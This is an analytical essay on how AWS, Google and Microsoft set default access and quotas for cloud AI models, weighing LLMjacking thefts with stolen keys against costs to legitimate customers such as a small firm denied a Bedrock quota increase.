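Conditional Access rules, service control policies and most spending caps do nothing until a customer sets them up. A provider could instead start every customer on restrictive settings and require those who want to use models to loosen them. Since 2024, Microsoft and AWS have made models easier to enable, while AWS and Google have put tighter limits on new accounts.

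### The case for open defaults

AWS's main argument for retiring the Model Access page in October 2025 was speed. It promised developers that it was "dramatically accelerating your development timeline". AWS was also under commercial pressure. McLaughlin's *AWS to Revamp Key AI Cloud Service to Close Gap with Google* reports that some customers found it easier to build AI applications on rival clouds such as Google's, and that AWS was preparing to revamp Bedrock in response. AWS did not mention competitors when it announced the change, so it is likely but unconfirmed that this pressure contributed to it.

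A single permission system is also easier to check. Under the old rule, an administrator who wanted to know whether a chatbot could call Claude had to look at both the chatbot's permissions and the Model Access page.

A manual step might even weaken security. If developers have to wait for an administrator each time they want to try a model, a company may give all of them management permission to avoid the delay. More credentials would then carry that permission, and those are the most valuable ones to a thief.

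The old step of enabling models did stop attackers whose keys could only call them, but AWS could also point out that attackers with broader permissions completed it anyway. By 2024 attackers were enabling models themselves, and CyberInsider reports that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 Bedrock requests on July 11 of that year alone. JINX-2401 submitted Anthropic's form too, and was blocked only by an SCP.

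### The case for closed defaults

Many customers never change a default. Leon found 2,863 exposed Google keys whose owners, including Google itself, could have restricted them to Google Maps. If Google's staff overlooked this setting, small companies can hardly be expected to catch it.

Those keys also became more valuable even though the keys themselves hadn't changed. Willison (2026) called it "very easy to accidentally enable Gemini billing" on a key that was already public. Something similar can happen with AWS keys that are older than Bedrock, which AWS launched in April 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*. Suppose a company created a key for a backup program in 2022 and, to save time, gave it permission for every action in the account. At the time, the worst a thief could do with the key was steal data or rent servers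 on the company's account. A thief can now also use it to run GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the company has never used AI.

The two defaults also differ in how much they cost when they are the wrong choice. If enabling a model takes $20 of a developer's time and a theft costs $100,000, the step breaks even by preventing one theft for every 5,000 accounts that complete it. Companies that never use AI don't pay the $20. Nobody knows whether a closed default would prevent that many thefts, partly because nobody has published a usable count. Duggan notes that Google's November 2026 report doesn't give the number of incidents or victims.

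#### Victims who had never switched the services on

The best evidence for closed defaults comes from incidents that Mandiant investigated. In several of them, the victim had never activated the AI services that the attackers abused, according to Sugue. The attackers used stolen keys to enable Bedrock, the Gemini API or similar services and ran up the bill in "minutes or hours", according to Marc David's *Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (2026).

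TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes two cases. In one, a group that Google calls UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable AI services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. In the other, an attacker signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements and picked premium models. UNC6993 had broken into one cloud instance through a misconfigured service account key, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

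So easy access to models can harm even a company that gains nothing from it. But the finding also counts against closed defaults that can be changed from inside the account. In these incidents the services were off, and the attackers turned them on with a credential they held or obtained. This is a stronger argument for a restriction that a stolen administrator's identity cannot lift than for bringing back the Model Access page.

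Incident reports probably understate how much abuse companies prevent by keeping the service turned off. If an attacker finds it off, lacks permission to enable it and gives up, the company gets no unexpected bill and has no reason to hire an incident response firm such as Mandiant.

Google advises companies to deny access to cloud AI services by default and grant it only where someone needs it, according to Duggan. Google's own platform is less strict, since anyone with the right management permission can switch on the Vertex AI API unless the customer has written a policy against it. Google also tells companies to treat any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical event, and it lists the log entries to watch for on all three clouds. Alerts on those entries should produce almost no false alarms at a company that has never used AI.

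### What tight limits cost legitimate customers

Ziva, a small software company, spent 16 days in May 2026 trying to get a higher Bedrock quota and failed. Its applied quotas were 10 requests per minute for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and five for Opus 4.6, against a published default of 10,000 for each. In the previous two weeks, AWS had refused 14% of its Haiku requests and 16% of its Opus requests. Ziva's *16 days, 4 channels, no AWS Bedrock quota fix* gives the timeline:

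| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Ziva asked for the default quota on all three models and opened a paid support case. |
| May 5 | AWS refused and said it needed to see a longer history of use. |
| May 6 | Support sent Ziva to the sales department. |
| May 11 | A salesperson offered to speed things up and sent a link to a meeting. |
| May 12 | The link did not work. |
| May 16 | Ziva had heard nothing more, and its quotas had not changed. |

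Ziva had also suggested a gradual increase, from 100 requests per minute to 1,000 and then 10,000 over 60 days, but AWS's quota tool didn't allow it. When a support agent tried to enter 47,000 tokens per minute for Haiku, the tool rejected the value because the minimum was 2.5 million. AWS wanted to see more use before it raised the quota, but the existing quota prevented that. Ziva asked how many months or dollars would be enough and did not get a number.

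This is Ziva's version of events, and AWS may have had reasons that it did not share. But Ziva had paid for support and checked that its software was not wasting requests, and it still had no way to get a quota between 10 and 10,000. It decided to stay with another provider.

Other new customers start with even lower quotas. Koo's *Ultra Low Bedrock LLM Rate Limits for New AWS Accounts?* reports limits of two requests per minute for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three for Claude Opus 4.5. One person testing a chatbot could exceed either limit by sending messages quickly.

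Established businesses have complained too. The Decoder reports that some startups, including Lovable and Praxis AI, were moving from Bedrock to Anthropic's own interface, as users complained of arbitrary limits and missing features.

### Why AWS might keep new quotas low

AWS told Ziva that the quotas would help it "avoid large bills due to sudden, unexpected spikes in activity". Ziva objected that Bedrock charges by the token, so a limit on requests does not protect anyone from a large bill. The limit does cap the bill, because each request has a maximum length, but it does so very loosely. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten ordinary requests a minute, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, cost about $65 a day. Ten requests a minute with 200,000 tokens of input each cost at least $2,880 a day. A token quota would limit the bill better, and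 AWS relies on token quotas alone on *bedrock-mantle*.

AWS spokesperson Kate Vorys has also described limits as a standard way to ensure "fair access" amid "unprecedented demand", according to The Decoder. PYMNTS quotes her calling it "false" that they were a response to capacity constraints. Yet internal documents obtained by Business Insider described "critical capacity constraints" on Bedrock in the summer of 2025. ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?* says the shortage drove Epic Games and Thomson Reuters to Google Cloud and cost Amazon tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

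| Possible motive for low quotas | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting customers from surprise bills | AWS gave Ziva this reason in writing. | Documented |
| Fair access | AWS's spokesperson gave this reason for its limits in general. | Documented |
| Fraud | AWS says that fraudulent use and payment history can affect quotas, but not that this is why new accounts start low. | Partly documented |
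| Scarce capacity | Internal documents described a shortage. AWS denies that it explains the limits. | Inferred |

Koo's comparison is a limited test of these explanations. Old AWS accounts that had never used Bedrock often started with 200 or more requests per minute for models where new accounts got two or three. For Claude Opus 4.5, an old account got 250 and a new one got three.

If AWS mainly wanted to prevent surprise bills, a dormant account should have a low quota too, because it has no history on Bedrock and a sudden bill would surprise its owner just as much. Fraud better explains the difference between old and new accounts, because an old account is much less likely to have been opened with a stolen card. Scarce capacity could also explain it, if AWS was rationing new customers and did not want to lower the quotas of old ones. Koo favors a version of this, arguing that lower quotas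 could break applications that established customers already run. Koo shows only a few accounts, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

### Whom each change protects

Low quotas for new accounts deal with people who open an account with a stolen card and never pay, so that the provider loses money. Restrictions on enabling models deal with the theft of an established customer's key, where the customer bears the cost unless the provider agrees to waive the bill.

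| Change since 2024 | Effect on fraudulent sign-ups | Effect on theft from established customers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft drops the Azure OpenAI application form | Removes a check on who is applying | Helps thieves with management permission at companies that had never applied |
| AWS retires the Model Access page | Almost none, since the fraudster is the account's administrator | Helps thieves with call-only keys |
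| AWS gives new accounts very low Bedrock quotas | Limits unpaid use | None for older accounts |
| Google caps Gemini API spending by tier | Limits unpaid use | Small, because the cap rises with the account's payments |
| AWS adds Bedrock to its quarantine policy | None | Restricts leaked keys that AWS finds |
| Google rejects unrestricted keys for Gemini | None | Blocks old keys that customers had published |

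AWS's two main changes were to open nearly all models to every account and to limit the damage from abuse only in the accounts least likely to pay. The combination therefore suits AWS but not its older customers, who got the wider access without the added protection.

The low quotas do limit the harm to honest new customers when a key is stolen. A thief with Ziva's key could have sent Haiku at most 14,400 requests a day. Ziva did not want that protection, but a company with a forgotten account might want it very much and does not have it.

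Koo recommends that developers look for old, inactive AWS accounts in their companies and use them for AI because they have higher quotas. The advice would be just as useful to a thief, since probably nobody is watching a dormant account and its quota is much larger. At 250 requests per minute, it allows 360,000 calls a day to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 4,320 for a new account.

The difference in who pays may explain why the providers acted first on new accounts. No provider has said so, though, and the last two rows of the table show that AWS and Google also put effort into dealing with thefts that customers would otherwise have paid for.

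### Designs between open and closed

#### Models off until an administrator first uses them

Azure and Vertex AI already work roughly this way, as does Bedrock for Marketplace models. The design prevents a key that can only call models from being used to call a model the account has never used. It doesn't prevent fraudulent sign-ups, and it failed in Mandiant's cases because the attackers could act as administrators.

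A stronger version would let only the management account enable models. An attacker who took over a member account could not then enable any models, however many users they created. AWS could enforce this with SCPs, which it already writes for its new type of account. This could add little work for companies, since they can already submit Anthropic's use-case form once for the whole organization. It would not help a company with a single account. The closest published recommendation is Google's advice to deny AI services by default, but customers have to set this up themselves.

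#### Quotas that follow an account's own use

All three providers consider past use when they raise a limit. Koo's dormant accounts belong to old customers who have never used the service, but this lack of use does not keep their limits low.

Suppose a provider set each quota at three times the account's busiest minute in the past month. An application that peaks at 20,000 tokens per minute would get 60,000. A thief using the account to run GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million output tokens, could spend at most $4,320 a day, compared with $72,000 under a flat quota of 1 million tokens per minute.

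The weakness of this rule is that a thief's use would also raise the quota. If the provider recalculated the quota every day, the thief's traffic would triple it each time, and the maximum bill would rise from $4,320 on the first day to $12,960 on the second and $38,880 on the third. The rule would also have done little to protect METR, whose normal use was already heavy. An online shop that expects ten times its usual traffic during a sale would have to ask for more quota in advance.

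#### A low cap that the owner can raise with strong authentication

None of the existing caps starts low and stays low until the owner proves their identity. The Gemini API's tier cap comes closest, but Google raises it automatically.

Google's November report recommends both spending caps and phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture. A small further step would be to require that proof to raise a cap. The provider would have to ask for it at the moment of the change, because attackers can steal a login that has already passed the check. UNC6993 used a fake portal to trick people into pasting in an active access token, which got the group past both passwords and MFA. The Hacker News reports that other attackers used stolen corporate credentials to generate new access keys that bypassed MFA.

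A fraudster could easily raise the cap on their own account because they would own the device that proves their identity, so the provider would also need to require a payment. An honest customer risks an outage that lasts until the one person with the device is available.

#### A delay before large increases

Google already makes new Gemini API customers wait before they reach higher spending tiers. A thief who steals an established customer's key can skip the waits because that customer has completed them.

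A waiting period before each large quota increase would apply to both old and new accounts and give the provider time to warn the owner. It would also delay a fraudster, perhaps until the first card payment failed. Jet Night's 500,000 calls took less than eight hours, so a one-day wait would have lasted longer than the attack. The wait would not have reduced the bill if the victim's quota was already high enough for those calls, so a delay works best with a quota based on past use. In the earlier example, a thief who tripled the quota every day could spend $56,160 in three days. If every increase took three days to take effect, the thief could spend at most $12,960 in that time.

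A fixed wait would be an improvement for a company like Ziva, which had offered to spread its increase over 60 days and still had no date after 16 days.
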